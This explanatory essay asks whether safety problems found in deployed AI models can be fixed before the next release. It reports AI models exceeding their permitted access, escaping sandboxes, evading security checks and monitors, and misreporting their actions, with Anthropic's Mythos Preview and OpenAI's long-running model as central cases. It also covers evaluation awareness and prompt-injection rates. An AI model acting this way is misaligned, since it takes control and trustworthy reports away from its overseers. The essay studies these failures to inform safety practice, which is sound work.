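# Can safety problems found in real-world use of AI models be fixed before the next release?

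## How models are released and why testing misses problems

Developers of large AI models test each new model before release, but some safety problems appear only afterwards, when millions of people use the model in ways its developer did not foresee and some of them try to do harm. The developer can study and correct such a problem, but by then it is often preparing a more capable model, which may have the same fault or a new one. Some developers defend releasing a model and correcting it as they learn from its use. Others would start with a small group of users or hold the release back, and some critics argue that for the worst failures, lessons from real use would come too late. Who is right depends partly on how a model reaches its users and why the tests along the way miss problems.

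### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Pre-training, the most expensive stage, trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using narrower sets of examples and rewards for good answers, and typically alternates this work with tests until the results are acceptable. Engineers then build the model into a product such as ChatGPT, with a chat interface, web access and often a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Such a filter is a safeguard, a protection outside the model's weights, so the developer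 can change it without retraining the model.

Pre-release evaluation overlaps with these stages. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in software, while others examine what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or stays within the limits of its task. The developer reports the results in a document called a system card. Outside testers sometimes take part, though their time can be short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research had three days to test the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

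Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this internal deployment, treats it as a key source of both benefits and risks. Developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that outsiders have little oversight of such use. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before any internal use. After a period of restricted use, the company let staff use the model widely as a coding agent, a system that carries out many-step programming tasks with little supervision. OpenAI reports that this experience shaped the safeguards in place at launch.

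Internal deployment is thus partly a test, but it can cause real harm. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that an advanced AI system could do damage while its developer is still testing it, unlike a car with a faulty brake line, which poses little risk to the public until it is on the road. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after two models under test played a part in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

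A model may also be released in steps. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to most paying customers over the following days. The first step is an example of staged access, in which a small, chosen group gets the model early. General release is when any customer can use it. From then on, the model handles production traffic (real users' requests and the model's answers), which the developer can monitor as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall the model after that, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

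Developers group their models into generations, a term with no exact definition. In OpenAI's naming, the first number marks the generation, and GPT-6 came just over a year after GPT-5. New models within a generation arrive much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, then published safety documents for an update of two sibling models on October 7 (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)), for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) and for a successor to Astra on November 17 (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)). "The next release" can therefore be eleven weeks away or a year away. A developer might fix a problem well within a generation and still ship two or three models that have it.

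### The correction loop

Correcting a problem that appears in use takes five steps:

1. Detect: a user, a monitoring system, an outside researcher or the victim of an attack notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Diagnose: the developer works out how often the problem occurs, under what conditions, and whether it stems from the training or from a gap in the safeguards.
3. Fix: the developer trains the model further, changes a safeguard or withdraws the model.
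4. Verify: the developer checks that the fix works and has not caused some other fault.
5. Ship: the corrected model or safeguard reaches users.

The question is whether a developer can complete all five before releasing its next model. A loop that finishes later may still protect users of the old model, but the developer will have released the new one without applying what it learned.

Diagnosis can be the slow part, because researchers still understand little of how models work inside, and how well a fix works depends on it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had misbehaved during internal deployment, and that the company had taken it offline while building new safeguards. Work on a fix therefore began before any customer had the model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for stopping. He thought that using such episodes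 to find the underlying problem could work, but he compared patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb.

OpenAI has since made parts of the process more formal. In September 2026 it published six reports on cases from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unexpected behaviour. Verifying a fix is still difficult because a developer whose tests missed a problem the first time has to rely on tests again to conclude that it is gone.

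### Misuse and misalignment

Two kinds of problem go through this loop. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. For example, a criminal might have a model search a company's network for flaws and write the code to break in. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Misalignment is behaviour by the model itself that its developer or user did not intend. OpenAI found an example when it reran its staff's past tasks with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated setting. A user had asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, repair the tests and merge the changes once certain conditions were met. Astra set up the helper but also enabled every action available across the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, and switched off human approval of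 each action. The task did not need such broad permissions, and the user had not asked for them. Excess access may do no harm for a long time, but it increases the damage that a later error or attack can cause.

Harm from misuse and harm from misalignment may look the same from outside. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the release-day summary for Astra, describes protections against harmful cyber actions by the model "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The difference matters considerably for the correction loop, however. An opponent who misuses the model will look for a way around the fix, but the developer can close that person's account. With misalignment there may be no opponent and no account to close, and the fault is present wherever the model runs, including inside the developer's own offices.

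Some cases fall between the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that somebody else's agent will read them and do something its user never wanted. The attacker is misusing the agent, but the attack succeeds only because the agent follows instructions it should have ignored.

### Why tests miss problems

Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", and it has several causes.

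One reason testing misses problems is that testers look mainly for failures somebody has already thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Nobody was tracking this behavior at the time, but the researchers later found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have caught it before release.

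Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on a test's details. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the permitted area that offered a shortcut to the answer. Astra never attacked it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also gave Astra hard hacking exercises, but in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond what it was permitted to do, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Both tests examined whether a model under pressure stays within its assignment, and anyone who had seen only the first would have overestimated how reliably Astra does so.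 OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in its test does not establish that the model will respect every boundary.

Test prompts may also differ from ordinary users' requests. Developers often choose difficult or adversarial prompts because these reveal weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate on such prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in daily use. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers in OpenAI's set of challenging prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but Williams and colleagues found that disallowed sexual content in production traffic rose from 53 to about 89 cases per 100,000 responses.

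A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Korzekwa recounts an early parallel from research on simulated evolution. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop replicating there. They did not need to understand what a test was, because selection favoured any organism that passed.

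Language models have richer clues that they are being tested, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py", and in some tests they mention their suspicions often enough to put the results in doubt. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more carelessly because it takes the situation for an exercise. UK AISI faced this problem in its own test of Astra, which often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 60 cases are weaker evidence of danger. But the institute noted that models from other developers had been involved in real security incidents after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

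A fixed list of known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) tests a model only against existing methods, but real attackers read the refusal and try again. OpenAI therefore also tests its models against automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. The number of attempts greatly affects the result. Using a benchmark of prompt injections, the security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 tries per scenario would succeed at least once against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for its predecessor. However, people who attack a public product can make far more than 15 attempts, and they can share what works.

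Some of the conditions under which people will use a model do not exist when its developer tests it. On September 29, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model but have their own cloud computer and browser and can follow up by email, text message and Slack. The company ran new tests for this setting, including one in which an agent had to respect the limits of a final task after working through a series of related ones. With five tasks in between, the testers flagged moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of samples, and with ten, in 19.7%. They saw no severe breaches, but the rise shows that the same model can overstep its limits more often after a longer run of work.

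In this case, the developer built the new setting and could test it first. Other companies also connect models to their own tools. Williams and colleagues say that changes such as new applications, third-party tools and world events can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test would miss some problems because it covers far fewer requests than real-world use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests after release.

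Suppose that a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure in the test is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations and a developer tests 1 million, the formula gives a 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%, chance of seeing it at least once. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need to test about 30 million conversations. (As a rule of thumb, the required number is three divided by the failure rate.) If the released model handled 50 million conversations a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, its users would encounter the failure about five times daily.

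By the same reasoning, a model that passes a test without a failure may still fail often in use. After 1 million conversations without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. At 50 million conversations a day, that still allows for up to about 150 failures daily. How serious this is depends on the type of failure, since 150 wrong dates would be a nuisance but one working recipe for a dangerous pathogen could be a disaster.

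One sighting may not be enough, since a reviewer can overlook a single odd conversation among a million. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's production traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed their review would reliably catch a type only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for several such types at once, they could expect to catch behaviour that occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 samples. That threshold is nearly 300 times the rate of the failure in the example above.

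Testers can do better than brute force by oversampling the situations in which a failure is likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Such methods still depend on the test queries resembling what users will eventually ask. If a new tool creates a kind of failure that none of the old conversations could have triggered, a larger sample of those conversations will not reveal it.

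## The case for releasing early and correcting from use

If tests before release always miss some failures, users will run into them, and a developer can at least arrange to learn from them. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each step to make the next model safer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the policy was controversial at first but had become the industry standard, and he counted it among the company's best decisions.

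### Learning from the current model

OpenAI set out the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for such systems from theory alone. A developer that released nothing until it had built AGI would get one chance to release it safely. If it released weaker models along the way, it could make its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low.

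OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what the models do, adjust the economy and write regulations. For example, Altman (2026) argued in *Our principles* that as models get better at cybersecurity, defenders should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This part of the argument does not depend on OpenAI fixing its models, because defenders can prepare for a new kind of attack even if the developer fails to train the model not to assist with it.

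Learning from one model can help make the next one safe only if the two are sufficiently alike. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) contrasts two pictures of progress. If AGI arrived in a sudden leap, developers could learn little about it from earlier models and could only rehearse by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect such a leap but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

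OpenAI does not treat this as a guarantee. In the same document, it called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones. It also expected that some models might be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Altman added in 2026 that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and that OpenAI may at times have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further.

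### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI traces the policy back to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In February 2019, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The company published a much smaller version, called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could build a similar model, but it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

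Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied GPT-2, some with access to versions not yet public. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the samples. OpenAI reported this in August and said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it was then releasing, could still change its plans for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda, but in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. Readers also rated the full model's texts only slightly more credible than those of the next largest version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, which made OpenAI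 more inclined to release the full model.

Because OpenAI was publishing weights, it could not monitor how people used the versions they downloaded, and it still controlled only whether to publish the next larger one. The lack of evidence of misuse was therefore weak evidence that none had occurred, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI has since come to see its caution as excessive. In 2025 it attributed the GPT-2 decision to its old belief in a sudden leap, and in 2026 Altman called the fear "a misplaced worry", though he said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, rejected the 2025 account, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). Brundage argued that nothing about the decision had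 assumed a leap, and that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one.

The record from 2019 supports him. In a report that VentureBeat quoted at the time, OpenAI's researchers wrote that staggered releases gave them time to analyse risks and let them use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

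Brundage worried that the retelling now sets up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist, and the company keeps shipping, unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's harmlessness is poor support for such a rule because nobody could be sure of it in February 2019. As thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and OpenAI released the model in steps to find out whether they were justified.

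### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI instead released its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. This arrangement, which began in June 2020, let OpenAI see how people used the model, limit that use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI started with a small private test and dropped the waiting list for access once it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

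OpenAI's experience of releasing GPT-3 is some of the best evidence for releasing early and correcting from use. Before the launch, OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, organised campaigns to mislead the public. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others were using the model to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common.

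OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that the greater risk was short posts that spread misleading content or drew attention to it.

Existing benchmarks did not help much either. Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts written in a different style from those of real customers, and some left out types of content that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company therefore built its own classifiers, AI systems that detect content such as hate speech and harassment. It used them to monitor its models' output and to filter training data. In this case, experience with deployed models improved the data for training new ones, as advocates of early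 release expect.

OpenAI could wait until after release to learn about spam because spam does limited damage. Even so, the company admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It had also filtered GPT-3's training data less strictly than it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. Brundage was the first author of this account, so his later dispute with OpenAI was over how much proof of danger to require before holding back, not over learning from use.

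### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

The most detailed recent example is an unreleased model that OpenAI took offline in 2026 and described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

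Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. This model often kept looking for ways around it. In one case it got past a block on outside access and posted results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. In another it evaded an automated security check and said so openly.

OpenAI's existing controls were poorly suited to tasks lasting hours or days because many of them checked one action at a time. Each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. The company's evaluations had also missed this behaviour.

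OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. It found that improving a model's results on evaluations of this kind also led to safer behaviour in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been doing less well as the work went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether it should continue.
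- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second session with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, after a resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines without good reason. Some of these belonged to other employees, and it failed to get into them. It also once tried to clear a blockage by shutting down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

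The last of these was harmless partly by luck. OpenAI also gave no figure for the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught. The replay covered only tasks on which the company already knew the model had misbehaved, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The model also did not always repeat what it had first attempted, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. More reassuringly, OpenAI restored limited internal access after the test and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

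OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode shows that real use can reveal what tests miss, and that a developer can act on it quickly. However, the whole process, from detecting the problem to bringing the model back, happened before any customer had access. The episode is therefore better evidence for learning from use than for releasing early. A public release would have exposed the model to more kinds of work and probably revealed more failures, but some of them would have happened on customers' systems. Withdrawing the model would also have been harder. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that even the internal pause took away a well-loved system and slowed the company's work.

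In his 2025 critique, Thezvi drew a useful distinction between open and closed iterative deployment. He argued that developers can responsibly take more risks in a closed deployment because they have much better options if something goes wrong. But a closed deployment can still leak. OpenAI quickly took down the results that its model had posted in public, but other people had already seen them and built on them. The company could not undo the leak, though it did little harm because the results were only a better method for training a small language model.

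OpenAI had not finished its work on containment either. In September 2026, another of its AI agents found a gap in an environment that should have had no internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI called this the first security incident of its kind since the Hugging Face breach in July and said it would not resume training that model. The changes described in July were for a model that staff were already using, while this agent was still in training.

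### Users as test subjects

Critics object that iterative deployment makes the public part of an experiment. In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared OpenAI to a drug company that sells a drug with known safety problems and promises to address them through gradual release. He argued that nobody would accept this from a drug company, and that AI developers, like drug companies, should have to test their products on informed volunteers under controlled conditions before selling them to everyone. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

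The comparison with medicine is also a partial defence of OpenAI. As Mizrahi noted, researchers keep studying a drug after approval, in a larger population and over a longer time. AI needs the same follow-up, because a trial with a few thousand volunteers would almost certainly miss the rarest failures. But a drug company must first show that its product is safe and effective, and Mizrahi complains that AI developers skip this step.

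Consent is harder to arrange for AI than for medicine. A patient in a trial takes the drug and bears most of the risk. With AI, the person harmed may never have used the product, as when a criminal uses a model to write a convincing phishing message. OpenAI's customers cannot consent on that person's behalf. The developer can reduce the risk to outsiders by limiting who gets the model at first. In this respect, the monitored internal use of 2026 came closer to what Mizrahi asked for than the launch of ChatGPT did.

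### When to stop

Mizrahi also called the phrase "gradual iterative deployment" empty as a safety measure, since releasing a product repeatedly does not by itself make it safer. thezvi supports the policy for current models, given proper precautions, though he suspects that OpenAI's main reasons for it are commercial. But he thinks it works only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

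Without a rule for when to stop, a developer can use almost any result to justify the next release. When the release of GPT-2 proved uneventful, OpenAI took this as a sign that its worry had been misplaced. It also saw the failures of 2026 as evidence that its policy worked. A critic could fairly ask what result would have counted against the policy.

In 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should halt a training run, release a model or withdraw one from use. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

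OpenAI made a more general proposal on November 30, 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI wants the whole industry to share these standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it conceded that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

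These thresholds would apply to progress in general, not just to decisions about releasing finished models. Altman had already argued in September that older safety frameworks focused too much on finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before any major training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This answers part of the objection, because the company has to justify the training run before it has a new model to learn from. But the thresholds are still a proposal, more than three years after OpenAI called for public standards.

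### The size of each step

The most serious disagreement is over whether the next model will be similar enough to the current one for lessons to carry over. Thezvi believes AI progress includes phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He sees several plausible examples in OpenAI's history, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

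OpenAI could respond by releasing models more often, and in 2026 it did release them only weeks apart. But frequent releases help only if behaviour changes little from one model to the next, and the long-running model showed that a steady improvement in ability can suddenly change what can go wrong. It was more persistent than earlier models and kept going where they had given up until it found a way through, which resulted in a kind of failure that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

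The same case also suggests that developers can cope with such surprises. OpenAI did not predict the change, but few people had access, somebody was watching, and the company could switch the model off. The policy can work even when a step is fairly large, if few people have access at first and the developer can reverse it.

Thezvi doubts that this will remain true of much more capable models. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including safety training, testing and monitoring, and expects one to catch what another misses. He argues that the skills a model needs to get past one layer would mostly get it past the others too, so they could all fail together. He also warns that when abilities grow exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will act too late. Some failures may allow no second attempt. OpenAI originally argued that gradual release would make such situations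 rarer, but it can do so only if a milder version appears first in a model that people can still monitor and shut down.

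## The case for limited real use before general release

A developer can look for such milder failures before it offers a model to everyone. It can restrict the model to its own staff or a small group of outsiders, and try new safeguards on a weaker model, where a failure would do less harm. People who favour this approach can agree with OpenAI that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but they disagree with it about how many people a developer should expose to a new model to find them.

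In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried all of these within 15 weeks:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff, after a day of checks |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Security partners in Project Glasswing |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model | Any customer, with new safeguards against cyberattacks |
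| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, in the same class as Mythos Preview | Any customer, with stronger safeguards |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 | Partners, without the cyber safeguards |

### Internal use as a first stage

Anthropic had usually let its staff use a new model as soon as test results during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview seemed so much more capable than earlier models that the company added a 24-hour review, in which a team examined the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company worried that a misaligned model could do damage from inside the company's systems. During the review, Anthropic gave access only to a small group and kept the model out of the tools in which agents act on their own.

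The team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, it replayed a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals, but the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic's research leaders then approved wider internal use.

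The most worrying behaviour was discovered only after that. One early version searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys, and found some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. Another was told to stop one evaluation job but stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

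Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It changed the model's training several times in response to the incidents, nearly all of which, including the most severe, involved versions earlier than the final one. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

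This supports the case for limited use, since Anthropic found a serious problem and reduced it before the public had the model. It also shows that a day of checks can establish little. Anthropic's automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred, and the short deadline led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also pointed out that the fewer people a developer admits to any limited release, the less varied their work will be, and the less it will resemble what the model does after general release.

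Mythos Preview's generally good behaviour made the danger harder to see. When Anthropic measured only the model's inclinations, every version the company had used seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can still put clients in greater danger by taking them on harder climbs. Staff trusted Mythos Preview with more difficult work and watched it less closely, so its rare mistakes had worse consequences. A test that gives both models the same tasks would miss this effect.

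Besides requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass tests before internal use, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted the copies of the model that it saves during training, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. OpenAI kept a significant number of jobs involving Astra paused until it could move them to environments that met the new security standard. But these precautions also slow the work that would reveal how the model behaves.

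### Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including flaws unknown to the software's developers. Attackers could use the same ability, so the company decided against general release, although its formal safety policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offered the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and a public report within 90 days.

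The partners could show what the model could do on real software they knew well. Anthropic reported in a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

The project also revealed a problem that testing the model could not have revealed, because it concerned the people who repair software. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and that they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. This matters for planning a wider release, because attackers could exploit any flaw that the model can find and nobody has repaired.

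The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic pointed out that developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and that publishing sooner would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details of individual flaws for a while, but in the meantime outsiders must rely mostly on a summary from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how its product is seen.

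The partners contributed much less about misalignment. Before the April announcement, Anthropic had received no reports of serious alignment incidents from its small pilots with outside organisations, although its own staff had encountered dozens. Differences in the amount of use and the level of monitoring probably explain part of the difference. Anthropic had an automated system reviewing its internal traffic, but it relied on partners to notice and report incidents in the pilots.

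Anthropic could not test safeguards against misuse through Glasswing either, because partners were using the model for the kind of work that those safeguards would have to block for the public. Anthropic needed another way to test them.

### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

Anthropic said in its April 7 announcement that it would put new safeguards on a less dangerous model and improve them there. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to all customers. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability specifically, and it added safeguards that automatically blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives writing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale as examples of what they block. Security professionals whose legitimate work was blocked could apply to a new Cyber Verification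 Program.

If attackers get past the safeguards, the model behind them is less useful to them than Mythos Preview would be. Meanwhile, the developer can learn from real use how often the safeguards block harmless work, which tricks people try, and whether its staff can keep up with complaints and appeals.

However, testing a weaker model cannot show how the stronger one tends to behave. For instance, Opus 4.7's users could not have discovered Mythos Preview's tendency to search for passwords if Opus 4.7 rarely did the same. Skilled attackers also have less reason to spend weeks getting past the safeguards of a model that is of little use to them.

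Even the safeguards may perform differently on another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests of prompt injections against models browsing the web. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (31.5% of attempts) and the newer, stronger Mythos 5 (29.7%). With equivalent safeguards, the rate fell to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 but only to 6.5% for Mythos 5. Anyone who had tested the safeguards only on Opus 4.8 would have expected far better results on Mythos 5. Anthropic then developed updated safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in the same test. The safeguards against prompt injections are separate from those against hacking requests.

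Anthropic has published little about what it learned from Opus 4.7. When it released the model, it said that experience with the safeguards would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. The lessons in its May 22 update are almost entirely about finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic also wrote in that update that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such models broadly. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. In the launch announcement, it said that it had been improving the safeguards for months and that Fable's extended earlier ones, but it did not describe what customers' use of Opus 4.7 had revealed or what it had changed as a result.

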